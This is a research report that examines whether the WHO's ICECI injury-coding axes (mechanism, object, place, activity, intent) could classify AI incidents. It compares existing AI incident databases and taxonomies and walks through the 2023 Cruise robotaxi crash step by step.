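# Using the WHO injury classification's axes of mechanism, object, place, activity and intent to classify AI incidents

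## How the WHO injury classification describes an injury

The International Classification of External Causes of Injuries (ICECI) is a coding system for recording how injuries happen. External causes are the circumstances that produced an injury (a fall, a crash, an assault), as distinct from the injury itself (a broken hip). The ICECI joined the World Health Organization's family of classifications in 2003. The best-known member of that family is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals and death registries in most countries use to code diagnoses. The ICD has long combined most of an injury's circumstances into one code, whereas the ICECI has a separate question for each kind of circumstance. Each question is an "item" in the ICECI manual but is more commonly called an axis. Coders answer every question for each case, independently of the others.

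Several public databases now collect AI incidents, meaning events that implicate an AI system in harm. A database may list a car hitting a pedestrian within a few entries of a chatbot's bad advice or a false arrest. The people who run these databases need to describe very different events in a way that lets people count and compare them, a problem injury researchers worked on for decades. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for coding AI incidents with the WHO injury classification, the International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI). Whether its axes would work for AI incidents depends on what they do for ordinary injuries.

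### One fall, seven answers

A woman is making dinner at home. She trips over the cord of a kitchen appliance and hits her head on the counter. At the emergency department she explains what happened, and nobody asks whether she had been drinking. A coder working through the seven core axes of the ICECI would end up with something like this:

| Axis | Question | Her case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (C1) | What part did human intent play? | Unintentional (code 1) |
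| Mechanism (C2) | How did the injury come about? | A trip, which belongs with falls (1.5), then striking an object (1.2) |
| Object or substance (C3) | What things played a part? | The cord and the counter |
| Place (C4) | Where did it happen? | Home (1) |
| Activity (C5) | What was she doing? | Unpaid work, here cooking (2) |
| Alcohol use (C6) | Did drinking play a part? | Unspecified |
| Other drug use (C7) | Did other psychoactive drugs play a part? | Unspecified |

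The mechanism and object rows each have two entries. Tripping started the event, so it is the underlying mechanism. Her head striking the counter caused the physical harm, so that is the direct mechanism. Each mechanism has its own object. The bottom rows read "unspecified" because the record doesn't include that information. If someone had investigated and couldn't settle the question, the entry would be "undetermined", a distinction that matters on the ICECI's intent axis.

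Independence means that one answer can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a relative had strung the cord across the kitchen on purpose to hurt her. Intent would change to assault (code 3), but the trip, the cord, the counter and the kitchen would stay the same. Suppose instead that she had tripped in the kitchen of a restaurant where she worked. Place and activity would change, but intent would not. From the same records, a product-safety regulator can find every case involving an appliance cord, whatever the intent or place, and a housing authority can find every fall at home. Neither had to tell the coder in advance what it would want to know.

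### Why injury researchers wanted something new

The ICD already had a chapter on external causes, which injury researchers had been criticizing since the early 1980s. CDC's *ICD Injury Codes and Matrices*, a guide from the US public health agency, divides an external cause into two components, "the vector that transfers energy to the body" and the intent behind it. The tenth revision of the ICD (ICD-10) combines the two in a single code. It has separate codes for accidental falls, falls as self-harm, falls as assault and falls of undetermined intent, but no code for a fall regardless of intent.

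Because ICD-10 combines mechanism and intent in a single code, the detail available about how somebody fell depends on what somebody intended. Accidental falls have twenty categories (W00 to W19), while a fall or jump as self-harm has one (X80) and a push from a height as assault has one (Y01). Tying the detail to intent makes little sense if the aim is to make balconies safer.

RIVM's *Relationship between ICECI and ICD-10* (2004), an extract from the ICECI manual hosted by the Dutch public health institute, attributes the classification's development to "dissatisfaction with some aspects of the ICD External Causes chapter" for purposes of prevention. The developers circulated a consultation draft in May 1998. WHO admitted the ICECI to its family of classifications in 2003, and version 1.2, whose codes appear in the table above, followed in July 2004. A paper for an October 2003 meeting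 in Cologne, posted online by WHO-FIC (2018), the network around the WHO classifications, describes the purpose as helping researchers and prevention workers define more exactly which injuries they are studying and answer questions about the circumstances.

The ICECI complements the ICD. It has no codes for the injuries themselves, so a hospital would still use the ICD to code a head wound. WHO's *International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI)* lists the developers' criteria, which include a separate axis for each main concept, usefulness for prevention, usability in many parts of the world and many kinds of institution, and comparability with ICD-10. Some of these criteria conflict. According to RIVM, the developers could not match ICECI codes to the ICD's finest categories for intent and mechanism without adopting the features that had made them want a new scheme. They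 instead matched the codes at a coarser level, using a table that the CDC had published for presenting injury deaths.

### Axes, modules and levels

Separate axes are one of the ICECI's three design features. Another is modularity, which means that a coder fills in some groups of extra axes only when a core answer calls for them. The five modules cover violence, transport, place, sports and occupational injury. In the accidental version of the kitchen example, the coder uses none of them. In the version with the malicious relative, the coder fills in the violence module, which has axes for the sex of the perpetrator and the context of the assault. ICD-10's external-cause chapter has no counterpart for either.

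The transport module records details that the core mechanism code leaves out. Every transport event has the core mechanism code 1.1, so the code covers a cyclist hitting a tree as well as a ferry accident. To find pedestrians struck by motor vehicles in traffic, an analyst combines that code with conditions on four axes of the transport module: how the injured person was travelling, their role, what they collided with, and whether it was a traffic event. ICD-10 has a handful of ready-made codes for the same group in its V series. Those are quicker to look up, but an analyst can't use them to select a group that the ICD's designers did not foresee.

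The third feature is hierarchy. Longer codes are more specific, and a coder can stop at whatever level of detail the record supports. Under mechanism, code 4.1 covers fire and burns generally, and 4.1.3 narrows it to fire and flame. A clinic with a paper form might record only the first digit while a burns unit records the third, and their data can still be combined at the level they share. The categories come from different sources. WHO notes that the economic activity axis comes directly from the United Nations' standard classification of industries, while the object axis drew on at least five national and international systems and matches none of them closely.

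Seven axes are a lot for a busy emergency department to record, so the recommended minimum is four: intent, place, activity and mechanism. The minimum record for the woman in the kitchen would be an unintentional fall at home during unpaid work. That is enough to count her among household falls, but it omits the cord. Anyone who wants to know which products are involved in injuries has to record the object axis as well. This matters for AI because the object axis is the obvious place to look for an AI system.

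*Data resource profile* (2021) describes how Korea's national survey of hospital discharges bases its injury questions on the ICECI, with four key elements of intent, place, mechanism and activity. A discharge with an injury diagnosis triggers these extra questions. The mechanism question covers the method or instrument that caused the injury, so it seems to include at least some of what the ICECI would record under object.

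### Mechanism against intent

An analyst can cross-tabulate any two independent axes. The standard table in injury statistics cross-tabulates mechanism and intent. CDC explains that its matrices are meant to group coded injuries so that countries can compare their figures. The rows below come from the version that RIVM reproduces, which has ICD-10 codes in the cells and the matching ICECI codes along the right and bottom edges.

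| Mechanism | Unintentional | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined | Legal intervention or war | ICECI mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | W32–W34 | X72–X74 | X93–X95 | Y22–Y24 | Y35.0 | 2.2.2 |
| Poisoning | X40–X49 | X60–X69 | X85–X90 | Y10–Y19 | Y35.2 | 6 |
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 | none | 1.5 |
| Drowning | W65–W74 | X71 | X92 | Y21 | none | 5.2 |
| Machinery | W24, W30–W31 | none | none | none | none | 3.2 |
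| **ICECI intent** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.1 | |

An analyst who wants all firearm deaths from ICD-10 data has to collect five separate runs of codes across the chapter. With ICECI data, the same request is a single condition, mechanism equals 2.2.2, and all suicides are a single condition on the intent axis. Somebody studying gun storage probably wants the whole firearm row, since a locked cabinet may prevent both a child's accident and a suicide, while somebody planning a crisis line wants the suicide column. The undetermined column matters a good deal for poisoning because coroners often cannot tell whether a drug overdose was an accident or a suicide. If the mechanism is clear, the case still counts as a poisoning, with the intent recorded as undetermined.

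In the machinery row, ICD-10 has codes for accidents with machines but no specific code for deliberately killing someone with one. Such a death would fall into a leftover category such as Y08, assault by other specified means, and the count would not show that a machine was involved. In the ICECI, the coder writes 3.2 for mechanism and 3 for intent, even if nobody foresaw the combination. This is probably the strongest reason to consider independent axes for a field like AI, where the next incident may well combine a technology and a motive that have not appeared together before.

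The table does not settle what counts as an external cause. Complications of medical care have their own row near the bottom of the full version, with a note that they have "controversial status as external causes of injury". This dispute matters for AI systems that help with diagnosis or dosing, because the harms they cause would be close to complications of medical care.

### What ICD-11 kept

The eleventh revision of the ICD, ICD-11, took over much of this design. It has two kinds of code. A stem code can stand alone. An extension code only adds detail to a stem code and can never appear without one. Coders link the two into a string, or cluster, a practice that goes by the name of postcoordination. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, work through a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks the right hip. Their cluster is:

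`NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266`

A slash joins one stem code to another, and an ampersand attaches an extension code. The codes before the slash describe the injury, a fracture near the top of the thigh bone (NC72.30), on the right (XK9K), running straight across the bone (XJ5V7), with the skin unbroken (XJ44E). The external cause comes after the slash and is an unintentional fall on the same level or from less than a metre (stem code PA60), involving a rug, mat or loose carpet (XE3WK), in the home (XE266).

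ICD-11 keeps object and place as separate dimensions, but mechanism and intent are at most partly separate. The stem code PA60 combines a low fall with the absence of intent, and the same fall is coded PG50 when the intent is undetermined. A coder therefore can't record a low fall without also choosing an answer about intent. In another example from Mabon and colleagues, a person bruises their left ear in a fall downstairs at home. The description doesn't mention intent, and the cluster uses PG50. In the ICECI, a coder could have recorded "fall" on one axis and "unspecified" on the other, but here missing information about intent is recorded as undetermined intent. The designers presumably kept mechanism and intent combined so that new figures would be comparable with decades of older ones. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes ICD-11's axes less independent than the ICECI's.

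For the woman in the kitchen, a minimal ICD-11 record could read NA0Z/PA60&XE266, meaning a head injury of unspecified type, an unintentional low fall, and the home. The cord and the counter would be added as further extension codes. This example is the report's own, built from published codes.

Two coders who build a description out of parts can describe the same thing differently. Mabon and colleagues give the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. ICD-11 has a ready-made code for it, but a coder can also link the code for unspecified retinopathy to the code for type 2 diabetes, and as of 2022 the software allowed this. ICD-11 has look-up tables, called sanctioning rules, that replace coders' own combinations with the official ones, but Mabon and colleagues acknowledge that the tables do not yet catch everything. The ICECI is less prone to this problem because each axis has a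 fixed slot on the form, though coders can still fill a slot differently.

### Which system is in use

According to WHO's page on the ICECI, WHO no longer maintains the classification, and its elements are now extension codes in ICD-11. ICD-11 is still updated. Find-A-Code's *NA0Z Injuries to the head, unspecified*, an entry in a commercial look-up service for medical coders, is labelled with the January 2026 release.

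Countries adopt new revisions more slowly than WHO issues them. CDC lists ICD-10 as the revision used for American deaths since 1999, and ICD-10-CM, a national adaptation, as the one used for non-fatal cases since October 2015. American injury data therefore still combine mechanism and intent in one code, and analysts use the matrix to separate them afterwards.

Designers of an AI incident database who want to exchange records with hospitals should use ICD codes, in whichever revision the hospitals use. But the retired ICECI is a better model for the structure of a new database, because its manual keeps mechanism and intent on separate axes from the start.

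## What AI incident databases record now

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are probably the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The AIID is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, whose human editors decide what to include. The AIM belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which uses language models to do the sorting. The AIID's own incident records are short, but outside groups have added detail using their own classification schemes, three of which now cover parts of the database.

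### Definitions, sources and size

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. The definition includes cases that no court or investigator has settled, as well as near misses, such as when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and only the circumstances prevented a crash.

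The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The Uber cars are therefore an incident in the AIID but would be a hazard in the AIM. The AIM's totals include hazards, so they are not counts of harmful events alone.

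Both collections depend heavily on the news. Anyone can nominate a report for the AIID, and its staff also search for cases. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) found that more than 99 percent of the AIID's reports were in English, and they expected it to undercount incidents outside English-speaking countries and to favour newsworthy harms. The editors have since looked for incidents in some other regions, and Atherton (2026) describes a batch of new incidents that includes a cluster from Kosovo.

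The AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep those that fit the OECD's definitions. Another model then writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles. The OECD has given two figures for the number of incidents and hazards this produces each day, around 10 and around 30. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the AIM as a separate event, which presumably inflates the count for long-running stories.

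Atherton reports that the highest incident number in the AIID was 1618 at the end of July 2026, with 148 numbers added since the start of May. The exact count of incidents may differ. The search page of the OECD's AIM listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards, with entries as recent as 29 September 2026. The AIM's total is about eleven times larger, probably more because it includes hazards and collects entries automatically than because the AIID's editors missed incidents. Neither total is a rate, since neither database measures how much people use AI.

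*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the basic fields in every AI Incident Database (AIID) record as of September 2024: an ID, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Agarwal and Nene found no field for location, sector, cause or type of harm. Choosing the date takes some judgment. The AIID's editorial guide tells editors to use, in order of preference, the date of the event, of the first harm, or of a legal filing or first report, and to use the publication date only as a last resort.

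The AIM's record has more structure. It includes the type and severity of harm, the affected stakeholders, the industry and the country, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

### CSET: the harm and its setting

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its scheme to identify and track harms from AI. An "AI harm" in this scheme has four elements: somebody or something that experiences the harm, the harm itself or a reasonable chance of it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the link with two crashes. In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behaviour had nothing to do with the crash,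 so this was not an AI harm. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so this was an AI harm.

An AI system counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if there were other causes. This is a rule for admitting cases, and an injury coder would still want to know how the harm came about.

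CSET distinguishes tangible harm, which is observable and verifiable (such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property), from intangible harm, which is not directly observable. Annotators for the AIID track three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It can be unclear whether an incident caused harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and note that people could disagree about whether the fans or the referee were harmed.

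The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines dozens of other fields beyond this core. Annotators record the sector, the city and country, the numbers killed and injured, the system's level of autonomy, any hardware it was part of, and whether someone developed or deployed it to do the harm. Among incidents with a recorded sector, the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 in information and communication and 28 in transport and storage.

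CSET's annotators record whether an incident occurred "in a domain with physical objects", because such incidents are more likely to involve damage or injury. They mark "yes" if the AI system is part of hardware that can act on physical things, like a car or a robot, and "no" if it only informs, detects, predicts or recommends. On a strict reading, they would mark "no" for software that recommends a fatal dose to a doctor, even though the patient dies of a physical cause.

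CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

### GMF: the technical failure

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a scheme for engineers. Annotators record what the system was for (say, translation), what technology it used (say, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models) and what technical failure led to the harm. News stories rarely describe the technology or the failure, so annotators mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable) and attach the passage that supports it (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*).

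The annotator starts with the goal, which is usually clear from the news, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then infers the likely technology from those incidents and general technical knowledge, and infers the likely failure from all of this. This is sensible when reports give little detail, although a wrong guess about one translation system could easily lead to the same wrong guess about the next. In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were "potential".

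GMF annotators give their best answer and label how sure they are, whereas injury coders use the ICECI's "undetermined" and "unspecified" when they have no answer. An AI incident database could use both kinds of label.

The most common known failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The term roughly means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Malicious use fits the scheme poorly. If somebody makes a convincing deepfake of a politician, the software has worked, so there is no technical failure to record. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents.

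### MIT: cause and domain

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks from AI, and its two taxonomies were originally a way to sort them. The causal taxonomy has three fields. "Entity" is the main cause (AI, human or other), "intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional, unintentional or other), and "timing" is whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

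The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents:

| Field | Counts |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

Timing barely distinguishes incidents, since 97 percent have the same value. Intent distinguishes them better, though the totals imply that at least 127 incidents are coded as both intentional and mainly caused by AI, which is not what an injury coder means by human intent.

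The domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains, with 23 subdomains on the AIID's page. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), a workshop review, groups it with the schemes that classify harm. That seems only partly right. "Discrimination and toxicity" is a kind of harm, but "malicious actors and misuse" is about who was responsible, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is about what went wrong. An AI voice scam belongs under misuse, in the subdomain for fraud and manipulation, and the taxonomy has no field for the victim's lost savings. ICD-10's external-cause codes have a similar problem, because coders have to record several kinds of information with one choice.

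### The OECD's reporting form

Perset and colleagues set out to design an incident reporting form that governments everywhere could use. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AIID, the AIM, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which 10 appeared in at least three of the four sources. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to the AIM using this form.

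Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. These hardly overlap with the ICECI's four-item minimum. Only the AI system's relation to the incident resembles an injury axis, and submitters don't have to enter a date or a country.

For that relation, submitters choose from six categories and can tick more than one:

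- **Direct cause:** a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes.
- **Contributing factor:** a traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency.
- **Failure to act:** a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions.
- **Overreliance and intentional misuse:** a doctor accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, or somebody uses facial recognition to surveil people without their consent.
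- **Human error:** a developer, operator or user makes a mistake.
- **Failure to comply with legal frameworks:** a system works as intended but breaks data protection law.

The fourth category covers both a trusting doctor and a malicious spy. Submitters can add an explanation in a text field, but an analyst who only counts ticked boxes can't tell the two apart. The ICECI records intent on a separate axis to avoid this problem.

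### The schemes against the injury axes

In the table below, "recorded" means a scheme has a field for the question, even if the answers it allows are coarser than the ICECI's. "Partly" means a field holds some of the answer. Free-text descriptions don't count, since they could contain anything. The AIID column uses the 2024 field list, and the AIM column uses the OECD's published summary of its fields. The last two rows cover sector and type of harm, which are included because AI databases might be expected to record them, although they are not core injury axes.

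| Axis | AIID core record | AIM | CSET | GMF | MIT | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Absent | Absent | Partly (system meant to do harm) | Absent | Recorded | Partly (misuse) |
| Underlying mechanism | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (technical failure) | Partly (AI or human cause) | Partly (relation to the AI) |
| Direct mechanism | Absent | Absent | Partly (harmful content) | Absent | Partly (some subdomains) | Partly (overreliance) |
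| Object | Absent | Absent | Partly (AI system, hardware) | Partly (AI technology) | Absent | Partly (system name, version) |
| Place | Absent | Partly (country) | Partly (city, country) | Absent | Absent | Partly (country) |
| Activity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Alcohol and other drugs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sector | Absent | Recorded | Recorded | Absent | Absent | Recorded |
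| Type of harm | Absent | Recorded | Recorded | Absent | Partly (some domains) | Recorded |

AI incident databases cover failure cause, type of harm and sector well only if an analyst pools their schemes. CSET covers only sector and harm, while GMF covers only failure cause. The OECD form comes closest to covering all three, with optional questions about faults in the training data and the model. Type of harm corresponds to the injury itself rather than to an external cause.

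No scheme has a field for what the affected person was doing. GMF's "goal" field describes the system's activity, so "autonomous driving" applies whether the victim was a passenger or a pedestrian. The OECD's list of stakeholders sometimes suggests the person's activity, since a "worker" was probably at work, but a "consumer" could have been doing almost anything. There is a similar gap for place, because the ICECI classifies places by type, such as a home or a road, and the name of a city doesn't identify the type.

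CSET's fields would record the Arizona crash as a death in the transport sector in Arizona. GMF's would record autonomous driving and perhaps a generalization failure, and MIT's would record an unintentional harm caused by AI. None of these fields would record that the victim was crossing a road on foot, which an ICECI coder would routinely record in the transport module. These codings are illustrative and are not the annotators' published entries.

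A reader can guess the missing steps in a car crash. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice and somebody dies, the reader can't tell from the same fields whether the person took the wrong drug or put off seeing a doctor. CSET annotators record whether the technology has a clear link to the outcome, but an answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe" doesn't show which of the two happened.

### The case for several taxonomies

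The AI Incident Database (AIID) deliberately hosts competing classification schemes. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, its 2021 post launching the first of these schemes, disclaims any "one canonical source of truth" and argues that reasonable parties can have good reasons to classify an incident differently. The database therefore accepts multiple reports and classifications of the same incident. Each contributing organisation remains responsible for its own scheme.

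Sidhu and colleagues broadly agree. They think conflicting definitions do damage because legal duties depend on them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, an event that counts as a "serious incident" must be reported within 2 to 15 days. But they think a database can use several taxonomies together, because each covers a different aspect of an incident. GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy cover why it happened, and CSET's covers what harm it did. Agarwal and Nene would prefer a single standard schema, because incompatible fields make it hard to combine data.

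The argument for several taxonomies is sound, but it depends on people applying them. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them across the whole AIID. The separate MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, however, uses a language model to label all incidents under its taxonomies. When Paeth and colleagues counted, 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. An analyst cross-tabulating technical failure against type of harm could therefore use at most 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, and fewer if the two sets did not fully overlap.

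The AI Incident Database (AIID) would in principle consider another taxonomy. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires that a new taxonomy not substantially duplicate the existing ones, and it favours taxonomies that somebody maintains and has already applied to incidents. A taxonomy based on the injury axes would meet the duplication requirement, if only because of its activity axis. It would do worse on maintenance and prior use, since WHO has stopped maintaining the ICECI and nobody appears to have published a use of it, or of the ICD's external-cause codes, for AI incidents.

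## Mechanism: how the harm reaches the person

None of the schemes that AI incident databases use has a full field for how the system led to the harm. The ICECI has one, the mechanism axis, which it defines as the way in which the person was hurt. It records a physical event such as a fall, a burn or a poisoning. "Carelessness" and "software error" don't qualify, because neither injures a person without a further event.

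### Energy and the body

The axis builds on a 1961 argument by the American psychologist James Gibson that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing. He listed the relevant forms of energy as mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. William Haddon, a physician who later became the first head of the US government's road-safety agency, added cases in which something interferes with the body's normal exchange of energy, such as drowning, which deprives tissues of oxygen. Together, these ideas define an injury as what happens when tissue receives more energy than it can bear or goes without something vital. The term "external cause" reflects the same thinking. According to NM-IBIS's *International Classification of Disease (ICD) Codes for Injury*, a page from New Mexico's public health data service, it refers to the external forces applied to the body.

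A short list of codes can cover nearly every injury because there are only a few forms of energy. The table sorts the ICECI's top-level mechanism codes by what happens to the body. This grouping is illustrative and isn't part of the manual.

| What happens to the body | ICECI mechanism codes |
|---|---|
| It receives or exerts too much mechanical force | 1 blunt force, 2 piercing or penetrating force, 3 other mechanical force, 7 physical over-exertion |
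| It gets too hot or too cold | 4 thermal mechanism |
| A chemical damages it | 6 exposure to a chemical or other substance |
| It gets too little oxygen | 5 threat to breathing |
| It receives an electric current or radiation, or lacks food, water or care | Within 98, other specified mechanism |
| Any of the above | 8 weather, natural disaster or other force of nature, 9 complications of health care |

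Code 99 is for records that don't specify a mechanism. The codes in the last row don't fit the energy account, since an earthquake is a source of energy and a hospital is a setting. Still, coders can nearly always classify an injury from an unfamiliar machine, because new technology mostly injures people through familiar forms of energy.

Haddon also used the energy account to work out how to prevent injuries. In papers from 1970 and 1973, he set out ten strategies, ranging from preventing the hazard from being created to repairing the damage.

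1. Don't create the energy (close the street to cars).
2. Create less of it (lower the speed limit).
3. Prevent its release (brake before a collision).
4. Slow its release or spread it out (brake early and gradually).
5. Separate it from people in time or space (pedestrian signals, footbridges).
6. Put a barrier in between (bollards).
7. Change the surface that people strike (softer hoods and bumpers).
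8. Make people harder to injure (treat brittle bones).
9. Limit the damage quickly (stop the car and call an ambulance).
10. Repair what can be repaired (surgery and rehabilitation).

The best way to prevent a harm may be to address something other than the most blameworthy cause. A shipper can keep teacups from breaking by wrapping them well, without finding out why porters drop boxes. A database that records only what went wrong inside an AI system therefore omits other points where someone could have stopped the harm.

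### The Cruise crash, step by step

When an injury follows from a sequence of events, coders using the ICECI record the underlying mechanism first and the direct mechanism second. For the woman in the kitchen, they would record the trip and then her head striking the counter. The rule is harder to apply to a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, which involved a pedestrian, a human-driven Nissan and a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

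The fullest account is the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. It combines a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise paid for both and blacked out parts of the technical analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two timelines and read the evidence more critically. The times below are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

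| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | She stops there, because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
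| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police cited both the driver and the pedestrian, and concluded that the driver was "most at fault".

In an illustrative ICECI coding, the underlying mechanism is a transport event (1.1), which began when the Nissan hit her. The direct mechanism is less clear. The robotaxi's bumper, its wheel and the road surface probably all injured her, and the Nissan presumably did too, so a coder could defend blunt impact, crushing or abrasion. Her position when the robotaxi hit her is also uncertain. According to Exponent, she landed face down in the lane, while Koopman concludes, partly from a remote operator's description, that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's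 hood before it ran her over.

With only one space for the direct mechanism, the coder has to decide which step did the most damage. Koopman writes that the second movement "undoubtedly led to a severe increase in pedestrian injury". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says only that it could increase the risk of injury. Neither document says which step caused which injuries. An AI version of the rule should probably allow several direct mechanisms, in order, and let coders leave their relative importance undetermined.

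Recording even two mechanisms would have improved on the first public accounts, each of which left out part of the sequence. The fire department reported a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives were determined to correct this, and showed journalists a video that included the Nissan but ended before the dragging. According to Cruise's own report, the company kept giving the public this incomplete version after its leaders had learned about the dragging.

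AI incident databases lose the sequence of events in a different way. The description on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 726* page mentions both cars, but the page's only classification is a set of machine-applied MIT labels. These list AI as the main cause, the outcome as unintentional, the timing as after deployment and the risk as "lack of capability or robustness". An analyst who filters by these fields can't find cases in which a human driver struck first.

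A broader label like "autonomous vehicle, physical harm" hides even more. The OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), an entry from about a month earlier, records the industry as mobility and autonomous vehicles and the harm as physical (death). The fire department had alleged that two stalled Cruise cars blocked emergency crews at the scene of a crash, but no one alleged that those cars had hit anyone. The alleged mechanism was a delay in care, which corresponds to a failure of Haddon's ninth strategy, and changing how a robotaxi reacts to a collision would not prevent that delay.

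### Where somebody could have broken the sequence

Each step of the October crash has its own countermeasures. While the woman was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. A slower approach would have left the robotaxi with less energy to dissipate later, whatever the Nissan did.

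The next opportunity came when the Nissan hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's. Exponent's summary says that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her would have avoided her completely, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point.

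The summary is more convincing about human drivers. Exponent estimates that they take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so a typical human driver would probably have hit her too, but a computer that recognised the danger might not have.

The robotaxi compares worst with a human driver in the dragging step. Its collision software wrongly registered a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this as a place to stop. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

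Cruise's recall addressed only this last step. The company updated the collision software in 950 vehicles so that a car would stay put after a similar impact. It estimated that without the fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update wouldn't have slowed the robotaxi in the crosswalk or made it react to the Nissan. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and its evidence included two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A database that recorded the mechanism step by step would show which of these problems the recall addressed.

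### Whether other AI harms have a mechanism

The mechanism axis suits robotaxi incidents because robotaxis hurt people in the same way as other cars. CSET's sector counts suggest that most AI incidents don't cause harm this way.

The case against extending the axis to these other incidents is based on the energy account. Injury mechanisms form a workable list because they all involve energy, and a body can only take so much of it. False statements, refused insurance claims and forged videos have no comparable physical quantity in common. On this argument, any list of AI mechanisms would be a mixed collection that might be incomplete and would come with no countermeasures.

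The injury codes are less tidy than this suggests. A fall and a punch both deliver mechanical energy, yet the ICECI separates them because different measures prevent them. The transport code even includes passengers who drown when a ferry sinks. The developers evidently chose their categories for usefulness and could use the physics to check that nothing important was missing. Categories for AI mechanisms could also be chosen for usefulness, but they would lack such a check.

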